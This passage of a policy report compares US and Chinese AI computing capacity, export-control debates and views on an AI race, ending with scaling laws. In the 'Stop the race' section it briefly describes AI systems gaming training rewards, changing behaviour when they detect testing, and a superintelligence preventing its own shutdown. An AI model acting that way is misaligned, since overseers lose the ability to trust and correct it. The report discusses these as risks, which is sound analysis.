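| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD MI430X | — | Announced for 2028 |

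Lux opened most of a year after the early 2026 date given by Converge Digest. The mission gets half of the machine's time, and AMD and paying customers use the rest. OLCF counts 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one node running for one hour). The mission's 1.75 million would keep 200 nodes, or 1,600 GPUs, busy all year. Split equally among 297 projects, that would be about five GPUs each, but a few projects get much more. AMD names three, on fusion plants, new materials and river forecasts, according to TechRadar.

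Equinox and Solstice are further behind. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, from October 2025, said construction for Equinox would begin immediately and the machine would arrive in 2026. ITPro reported that it would arrive in the first half of that year. Yet at the end of June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages".

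In July Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build a centre with 100,000 GPUs. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to supply the chips and that the laboratory expected most of the money to come from outside the federal government. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private finance within 18 months. The centre is probably Solstice under another name, since the site, supplier and number of GPUs match. If so, the government announced its largest AI computer at least nine months before it had found funding for it.

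Nvidia called the 100,000 GPUs record-breaking at the time, but a private cluster has since reached that size. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Abilene, Texas, according to *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*, a company release on Investing News Network.

The remaining machines follow the Energy Department's usual practice of replacing its supercomputers every few years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* gives 2028 as the date for Discovery, which will run both simulations and AI. Mission is for classified nuclear weapons work, and Vision is for open research. Doudna will serve the thousands of scientists who use the department's computing centre at Berkeley. Until these machines arrive, the Genesis Mission depends mainly on older computers such as Frontier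 at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne.

### Federal land and power lines

The US government also helps companies build their own data centres. In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 of its sites that might suit AI data centres, including Los Alamos and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear warheads. It said the sites offered secure land, room for power plants and the chance to work with nearby laboratories. In July it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as the first four sites. Developers would lease the land and pay for the buildings, and in many cases for the power supply. An executive order issued the same month speeds up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts (MW).

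In September 2025 the department began Speed to Power, which aims to identify large power plants and transmission lines that developers could build soon, and to support them with federal funding and authority. A data centre may take two years to build and a long transmission line ten, so the computers often cannot start until the line is finished.

### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's demand for computing comes from the east coast, while land and electricity are cheaper inland. In February 2022, the central government launched the East Data, West Computing plan to move part of the work west. The plan named eight national hubs. Four are around the population centres of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing, and the other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Within the hubs, planners marked out ten clusters of data centres.

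Distance limits which computing work can move to the hubs. A signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, and network equipment adds more. That delay is too long for some financial trading and industrial control, but it hardly matters for backups, film rendering or a training run that takes weeks. Under guidance from December 2023, the hubs were to take more than 60 per cent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

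The plan has had mixed results. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that some of the data centres are idle and that operators have to work hard to sell their capacity.

The Chinese government is building a national integrated computing network. Customers would buy computing much as they buy electricity, and a scheduling system would send each job to a centre with spare machines. In Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the National Data Administration reports that a trial platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can so far schedule 110 exaflop/s, 7 per cent of the 1,590 exaflop/s of AI capacity that the agency counted at the end of 2025.

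### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more high-performance AI computing and better national coordination, Ma reports. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a separate plan with a target of 9,800 exaflop/s by 2030 and clusters of up to 100,000 accelerators for the most demanding projects, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). The ministry also wants computing centres designed for inference and more use of Chinese chips.

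The target is modest by recent standards. To meet it, capacity would have to grow by about 37 per cent a year from September 2026, compared with the 146 per cent the ministry reports for the previous year. At the recent rate, China would pass 9,800 exaflop/s in early 2028. Officials may expect chips to stay scarce, or they may prefer a target they are sure to meet. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur project a similar total of 10,524 exaflop/s for 2030, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

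24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports a forecast by Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a state research centre, that inference (running models rather than training them) will account for 85 per cent of China's AI computing by 2030.

Chinese local governments subsidize the use of computing power as well as its supply. Many cities give small companies vouchers that cover part of the price of computing time, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of them in July 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres with Chinese chips, but not for those with foreign chips. Chinese accelerators generally need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount partly offsets the extra cost of running them.

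The central government has also restricted the use of foreign chips directly. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Private companies have had more freedom. Early in 2026 the government let the AI developer DeepSeek buy Nvidia's H200, according to Exame.

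### What the 2,592 exaflops include

These are the official figures for what the Chinese government calls intelligent computing capacity:

| Date | Exaflop/s | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| September 2025 | About 1,054 (from the 146% growth rate) | Industry ministry |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
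| July 2026 | More than 2,450 | National Development and Reform Commission |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry ministry |

The June figures come from People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* and from Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*. The ministry's numbers are consistent with one another, since 2,185 is 177 per cent more than 788, as it claims. Figures from different agencies are less consistent. Together they imply that capacity grew by 51 per cent in the last three months of 2025 and then by only 63 per cent in the next nine. They also imply growth of at least 12 per cent in July 2026, but no more than 6 per cent in August and September together. Builders may have rushed to finish projects before the end of 2025, but the agencies probably count somewhat different sets of machines.

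The ministry doesn't state its number format, but it is most likely 16 bits. IDC and Inspur, whose reports use 16-bit operations, forecast 2,576.5 exaflop/s for 2026, close to the ministry's figure. A switch to 16 bits would also account for much of the growth in the ministry's totals. It reported 70 exaflop/s of AI capacity for the end of 2023, when Chinese officials generally counted 32-bit operations, and the elevenfold rise over the next 18 months is hard to explain by new chips alone.

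That supports the higher estimate of 2.6 million H100-class chips, but even a 16-bit total could be inflated. Chipmakers often advertise double the usual peak speed for networks in which half the weights are zero, and few training runs can reach it. If data centres reported the doubled figure, the real total could be as low as 1.3 million.

Electricity gives a rough check on whether the figure is possible. The National Data Administration counted 13.73 million "standard racks" at the end of 2025. Chinese statistics define a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so together they could supply about 34 gigawatts (GW). The equivalent of 2.6 million H100s would need about 4 GW, or perhaps twice that with less efficient chips. The racks also hold ordinary servers, but they clearly have enough capacity for the AI chips too.

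How the chips are spread out matters more for training. ServerNews reports that China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each by the end of June. If each site had just over 10,000 H100-class chips, they would make up about a fifth of the national total. Some are much larger, such as the Sugon cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 accelerators, but much of the capacity is probably in small sites. The two largest American sites have about four-fifths of the Chinese total. Chips spread across hundreds of sites can handle many chatbot requests, but they cannot train the same models as chips at one large site, because training needs very fast links between chips.

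These figures include idle chips. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of China's new computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built many of the data centres during the rush that followed ChatGPT, often in places with few customers. Demand has since risen a great deal. Global Times reports that Chinese AI services processed about 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day in mid-2025, and that a government spokesperson put the number at several hundred trillion by July 2026. The share of idle machines has probably fallen, although no comparable estimate exists for 2026. It may also differ widely between an Alibaba cluster and a county data centre with old chips.

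### Public and private spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Most of this goes into data centres, though some pays for warehouses and offices. At that rate, the four companies spend as much as the Genesis Mission's $5 billion every two and a half days.

The best official figure for China's spending is the ministry's investment goal for information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Exame reports it as 3.8 trillion yuan ($534 billion) and ServerNews as 3.7 trillion. The higher figure works out to about $107 billion a year, or a seventh of what the four American firms planned for 2026, and it covers telecom networks as well as data centres. Neither report gives the state's share of the investment.

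In late 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast that China's largest internet companies would invest more than $70 billion in data centres in 2026, about a tenth of the American figure. This is the closest match for private spending alone. Alibaba set aside 380 billion yuan for computing and AI over three years, starting in 2025, or about $18 billion a year, while the four American firms average $181 billion each.

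The state funds a larger share of AI investment in China than in the United States. Bank of America estimated that China's AI investment would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, with the government supplying up to 400 billion. The figure is uncertain because state telecom companies, local investment funds and private firms often share a project. If it is roughly right, public money paid for more than half of China's AI investment that year, compared with a tiny fraction in the United States.

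### Electricity

China's grid has much more spare capacity than that of the United States. China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 53 GW. The gap in usable electricity is smaller, since solar panels produce nothing at night, but still wide. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 data centres used about 180 terawatt-hours in the United States, more than 4 per cent of the country's electricity, and about 100 terawatt-hours in China, or roughly 1 per cent.

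American developers mainly struggle to connect to the power grid. A large cluster needs as much power as a city, and before connecting it, the grid operator must study whether lines and power stations can handle the load. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

Requests for grid power far exceed supply in Texas, where OpenAI has its Abilene site. By the end of 2025, developers had asked the state's grid operator to connect more than 200 GW of large new loads, over twice the state's record demand. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places and build in only one. The operator still has to plan for them, and Texas has since paused grid approvals for data centres. Sites already connected can keep running, but the pause gives companies a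 reason to build their own gas plants, which they can often start sooner than they can get a grid connection.

The public machines face the same difficulty. With cooling, Solstice would need close to 200 MW, more than six times what El Capitan draws. Argonne would have to secure that power as well as the $6 billion.

Electricity is seldom the first limit on computing in China. Envision, an energy company, opened a data-centre campus near large wind farms in Inner Mongolia in August 2026, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Cheap power also lets Chinese operators use inefficient chips. A cluster that uses twice the electricity for the same work is expensive to run in Virginia, but much less so in Gansu, where the electricity bill is cut by half. But the supply of good chips constrains Chinese developers more than electricity does, and power cannot replace chips they are unable to buy.

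### What the public machines add

Lux adds the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, 0.5 per cent of what the two largest private American sites have. Equinox and Solstice would add the equivalent of about 275,000 more, since a Blackwell GPU is roughly as fast as two and a half H100s. That would be a large cluster by 2026 standards, but most of it has no opening date, and private clusters will have grown by the time it opens.

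In China, LineShine adds about as much as Lux does. The national computing network can direct the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s, the largest pool of AI computing that either government is known to control for civilian use. The pool is spread across many sites with different chips, so it suits inference and small research jobs. The 100,000-accelerator clusters in the ministry's plan would add much more capacity for training large models, if Chinese factories can supply enough chips.

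The American machines matter mainly because of who can use them. University scientists can rarely afford to rent thousands of GPUs for months, and the Genesis Mission gives some of them that computing time for free. Weapons designers at Los Alamos need a computer that can hold nuclear secrets, which an ordinary commercial cloud cannot.

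## The main views on what the two countries should do

Both governments plan to build more computing power, but officials and researchers disagree about what it is for. Most American officials want a larger lead over China. Some would get it by building faster, and others by keeping chips away from Chinese companies. A third group would sell China older chips to keep it as a customer. Critics say that a race endangers both countries, or that China has not entered the race Americans describe. The Chinese government sees American containment as the main problem.

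A government can act on several of these views at once. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The same week, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggested that Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, once newer designs have overtaken them.

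### Outbuild China

The most ambitious proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all twelve commissioners asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

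The commissioners wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Defense Secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defence purchases. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so Nvidia would have to fill the programme's chip orders before those of its commercial customers. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. The later Genesis order also used the Manhattan Project as a comparison, but for scientific research rather than AGI.

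Five months before the Commission reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, had set out a fuller argument in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China is still in contention. The steps of his argument, as the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists them, are roughly these:

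- AGI will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later.
- Superintelligence will speed up all of science and technology, including weapons research, so the country that has it first can overpower the others.
- If China is first, it may be able to set up a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.
- Electricity will limit the growth of data centres more than money will, but the United States can generate enough at home with natural gas.
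- Controlling AI that is smarter than people will be difficult but is probably possible, with enough resources.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and guard its research much better. He warned in June 2024 that the country would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to China's ruling party within one or two years, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He expected the government to take charge of an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also thought that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leading country could use some of that time for safety work at the critical moment.

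The essay is now more than two years old, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that its forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a security project, but the government has struck commercial deals and loosened some export controls.

The Trump administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and promises that winning will bring prosperity and national security. The plan treats regulation and electricity supply as the main obstacles. It contrasts American energy capacity, which it says has stagnated since the 1970s, with China's rapid expansion of its grid. Companies would build the infrastructure, and the government would help by speeding up permits, opening federal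 land and steering AI funding away from states with AI laws it considers burdensome.

Unlike a Manhattan Project, the administration's plan leaves the choice of what to build to the companies. Aschenbrenner wanted the state to run the decisive programme, and the Commission wanted it to be the main customer. The plan includes some safety work. The full text, which a Georgetown University database reproduces as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and calls for research on interpreting and controlling them. It also asks federal agencies to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making weapons, on the grounds that dangers in American models indicate what adversaries will soon have. None of these tests would require a company to stop if the results were bad.

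### Deny China the chips

The House Select Committee on China has pressed for tighter export controls under its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. He welcomed the November 2026 rule in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said, adding that the rule would help protect the American lead. Moolenaar will probably lose the chair in January, because the Democrats won the House in November, but tighter controls have support in both parties. The twelve commissioners who called for an AGI programme also wanted more staff and data for the office that enforces export controls, and a task force to study how well the controls work.

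The theory behind denial is that a country needs large numbers of advanced chips to train the best models, and the United States and its allies control several of the steps needed to make them. The Action Plan describes these positions as near-monopolies. If every country with such a position refuses to sell, China has to reproduce the whole supply chain, which would take years.

The refusal has to be complete to work, so the administration's proposals mostly aim to close gaps in it. According to the text in AGORA, the administration wants controls on the components of chipmaking machines, since existing rules mainly cover complete machines. It also wants to use features in the chips to check which country they are in. It would press allies not to "backfill", meaning to sell China what American firms no longer can, and would threaten tariffs against those that do.

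Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known argument for denying China advanced chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that rivalled American ones, and many commentators took this as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei replied that costs fall constantly and developers spend the savings on better models, so demand for chips keeps growing. He expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

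On those premises, the controls determine how many countries will have such AI. If China can get millions of chips, it will match the United States in AI, and Amodei feared that it could then pull ahead militarily by putting more of its talent and money into weapons. If it can't, the United States and its allies will lead alone, at least for a time. That lead might last, because strong AI systems can help build stronger ones.

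In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Nvidia's H200 chips would let Chinese developers build clusters comparable to the best American ones at a somewhat higher cost. The H200 is the best chip in Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. The institute also pointed out that factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips a year, so sales to China leave fewer for American buyers.

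### Sell China older chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the export controls have backfired. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years. He argues that China will have AI whether or not it can buy American chips, and that the open question is whose chips it will run on.

His argument depends on software. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, which works only on Nvidia's chips. A developer who switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest a lot of code, so few will do it while they can still buy from Nvidia. If developers have to switch, they will improve Huawei's software as they use it, and Huawei will earn money to design better chips. In time, Huawei could compete with Nvidia in other countries too.

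Some American officials took up this argument in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that July that the United States should sell China its "fourth best" chip, enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that global market share was the measure of who was winning. Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, and his suggestion about Blackwell follows the same rule of selling chips that American companies have moved beyond.

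The Action Plan uses similar reasoning about friendly countries. It recommends exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and calls a failure to meet their demand "an unforced error" that would send customers to rivals. But it would deny the same chips to adversaries. Huang is, in effect, asking the administration to apply to China the argument it makes about allies.

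Moolenaar opposed the H200 sales because he expected China to copy Nvidia's technology and then drive the company out. He and Huang therefore make opposite predictions about what Chinese buyers would do with good American chips. Huang and Amodei also have money at stake, since Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors are short of chips.

The effect of selling chips to China depends heavily on how much slower they are than the chips America keeps. Chips that are too slow will not keep Chinese developers away from Huawei, but chips fast enough to do so will also help them train strong models. Supporters of sales accept this drawback in exchange for influence.

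### Stop the race because it endangers both sides

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against all three American strategies on the grounds that the United States could lose the race, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. They don't claim that superintelligence is certain or imminent, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that many researchers now expect it within a decade.

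One argument against racing is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win. Another is that American policy could create the competitor Washington fears. China does not appear to be sprinting now, but it may feel compelled to start if the United States convinces it that a race is under way.

One view is that a race could make war more likely, partly through automation. As military AI speeds up, leaders have less time to decide in a crisis, and some governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as Dead Hand, and a weaker nuclear power that is losing ground might want something similar. Current AI can be deliberately manipulated and can miss context that a person would grasp, but officials under pressure may rely on it too much.

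Another danger is that each side could go into a confrontation expecting to win, because their relative strength is uncertain. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but nobody has a reliable way to measure AI capability, and one side may also have broken into the other's networks without being noticed.

The third possible cause of war is a country's fear of falling permanently behind. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because the defender could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and his co-authors reply that even mistaken fears can make a government quick to attack. A state that saw its rival's AI improving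 itself rapidly might take risks like those of the Cuban missile crisis to stop it. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces much of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

They also say both sides might refrain from attacking because both have nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. The last reason also weakens their wider case, since leaders who do not believe in superintelligence have little reason to race towards it.

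The risk of losing control of AI has no close precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI partly by rewarding results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Good behaviour in training does not show why a system behaves well, since a system with different goals might act the same way until circumstances change. Some current models can also often detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them, simply by using resources they need, and it would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

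A race raises this risk because safe AI takes longer to build than unsafe AI. Competition shortens the time for safety research and draws money and staff away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work together. Even if most developers are careful, the least careful one may finish first. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

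Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's idea of a comfortable lead. He assumes, they say, that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then impose a safety regime on Beijing without unacceptable harm. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. A lead also gives time for safety only if the government wants to use it that way, and they doubt that the Trump administration does.

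Some writers suggest remedies that are modest compared with the risks they describe. They review proposals for a moratorium, an international agency and a single international laboratory, but are unsure whether inspectors could verify a limit or whether governments would let them in. They also expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware eventually, which would make any limit on large computers ineffective. They have more hope for joint research on safety, and for each country publishing what it learns even if the other does not, because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

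Supporters of sharing AI safety research cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a lock did not make a Soviet warhead more powerful, whereas a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. A government may therefore want to keep its best safety research secret.

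### The race is misdescribed

Some critics think the American debate starts from a false picture of China. On the day the Commission published its call for an AGI programme, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the call rested on "threadbare evidence". *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), by the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, goes further. It concludes, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this view, some of those actors probably believe the story, but it also benefits technology companies that lobby against regulation.

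Supporters of this view argue that the signs of a race are largely missing. Neither country keeps its AI research as secret as the early nuclear programmes were, and the United States has sold China powerful chips. Chinese policy also heavily emphasises everyday use. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 aim for AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but set no date for AGI.

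There is evidence on the other side too. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has said that his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a path to superintelligence at a company conference in September 2025. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to use a "whole-nation" system to master advanced chips and basic AI software, and to keep AI development focused on applications.

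China is clearly competing to lead in AI, and some of its companies want to build superintelligence, but nobody has shown that the state has a programme that puts superintelligence ahead of other goals. Such a programme would probably gather the country's best chips at a few sites, whereas the government's figures suggest that much of the capacity is spread over many small ones. This is weak evidence about intentions, because a government that wanted to race to build superintelligence but lacked the chips might look much the same from outside. China also has unlisted supercomputers, so a secret programme is possible. The evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim better as a description of China's public policy than as a prediction of what China would do with more chips.

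Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies how past industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. He finds that countries rose by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through the whole economy, which took decades. The usual account is that they rose by dominating a new industry and taking its profits.

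One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States overtook other powers because it had many more ordinary engineers who could bring new machinery into many kinds of business. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computers through its economy. Ding therefore advises governments to train large numbers of people to use AI and help ordinary firms adopt it, and to worry less about which laboratory has the best model.

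Ding does not conclude that China is winning. In earlier work he found that the country was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so Americans who looked only at its research tended to overrate it. The Action Plan partly agrees with him about adoption, calling "limited and slow adoption" the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI, especially in large organisations.

Ding and Aschenbrenner disagree most sharply about whether AI resembles earlier technologies. Electricity did not do the work of improving itself. If AI can do most of that work, a small lead could grow too quickly for adoption to matter, and Ding's historical cases would be a poor guide. If AI spreads only as fast as firms and their staff can adopt it, a few months' lead in the best model gives little advantage.

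### Beijing's stated view

Chinese official texts present AI as a technology that every country has a right to develop. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objects to exclusive blocs and to the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. It does not name the United States, but American export controls are the obvious target. It also calls for AI to remain under human control.

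Beijing's answer to the controls is self-reliance. Two successive five-year plans, covering 2016 to 2025, made it a national priority, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Chinese leaders want domestic chips and software partly so that no foreign government can cut off the supply. Lutnick's remark about addiction strengthened this resolve, at least for a time. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials had found the remark insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chip he was talking about.

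The policy also includes open models. A company that downloads a model's weights can run and change it on its own machines, and the original developer can't withdraw it. Jin and colleagues compare this with Huawei's decision to build an open operating system after it lost access to parts of Android. They also note that Xi urged China and other countries to support open-source AI and cooperate on it at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference. Openness also serves Chinese interests abroad, since foreign developers who build on Chinese models may come to rely on them, much as Huang hopes Chinese developers will rely on CUDA.

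The main Chinese proposal on international rules is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Its thirteen points cover much more than safety. The plan calls on countries to build data centres and clean power faster, agree common standards for computing power, and help poorer countries get access to it. It also calls for risk assessment, different treatment for different levels of risk, and shared information about threats, with the United Nations as the main place for negotiation. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

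The plan doesn't limit the size of training runs or require inspections of data centres. It calls for more computing power in more countries, which suits the Chinese government because it wants to end its chip shortage and win support from developing countries. The safety provisions may still be sincere, but they require China to give up very little.

American officials reject much of this. Under the July 2025 strategy, they intend to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi told him there that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to CNA, which cited the Chinese account. But Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the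 new chip rule before the summit, so the two leaders may be closer on safety than on chips.

### What each view assumes

Some of the people named here have never addressed all five questions in the table. For the questions they haven't addressed, the table gives the answer their argument depends on or lists them as having no clear position.

| View | Does compute decide the lead? | Do export controls work? | Who should own the machines? | Does a lead buy safety? | Can limits be checked? |
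|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbuild China | Largely, if the electricity is there | Yes, as a supplement to building | Companies; Aschenbrenner wants a government project | Yes, for Aschenbrenner; for the others it mainly buys power and security | Aschenbrenner expects a US-led regime after a US win; the others do not rely on limits |
| Deny China chips | Yes | Yes, if allies join and enforcement is strict | Companies in the United States and allied countries | Yes, by keeping the strongest AI out of Beijing's hands | The location of chips can be |
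| Sell China older chips | Only partly; developers and market share also count | No, they help Chinese chipmakers | Companies, including Chinese ones that use American chips | No clear position | No clear position |
| Stop the race | For now, but less as algorithms improve | No clear position | Open; options include an international laboratory | Not reliably, and seeking one adds danger | Doubtful, and harder over time |
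| The race is misdescribed | No, adoption matters more | They miss the main source of national strength | No clear position; wide access matters more | No, and talk of a race may start one | No clear position |
| Beijing's stated view | It matters, but open models and domestic chips can make up for a shortage | They are illegitimate and a reason for self-reliance | State and private owners, with wider access for poorer countries | No, one country's dominance is itself a danger | Favours UN rules, but proposes no inspections of computing power |

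## How far computing power decides who leads in AI

Americans who want to outbuild China and those who want to deny it chips both assume that the country with more computing power will have the better AI. The way companies train models supports this assumption, but other things must matter too, because Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of the best American models with a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

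The work in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the network's weights, and tokens are pieces of words. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust them, or about six in all. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for any one token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations (FLOP). A cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips running at 40 per cent of peak could do that in under half a day.

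In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and measured how the error in predicting the next token changes with compute. In their fit, error was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the company's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large, with about the same compute. They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

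error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

More compute cannot remove the 1.69 of error that comes from text being partly unpredictable. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size (N) and training data (D), the rest of the error falls roughly as C^−0.15, where C is total training compute, so halving that part takes about 90 times the compute. A later refit of the same data implies about 50 times.

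A tenfold advantage in compute reduces error modestly. But small reductions in error have brought large new abilities, such as writing working programs, and the scaling laws do not predict which abilities will appear or when.

### Reinforcement learning, inference and experiments

Developers now use compute for much more than training models on text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Generating the attempts takes much of the compute. Compute used during inference also affects quality, because a model usually gives a better answer to a hard problem when it generates more tokens.

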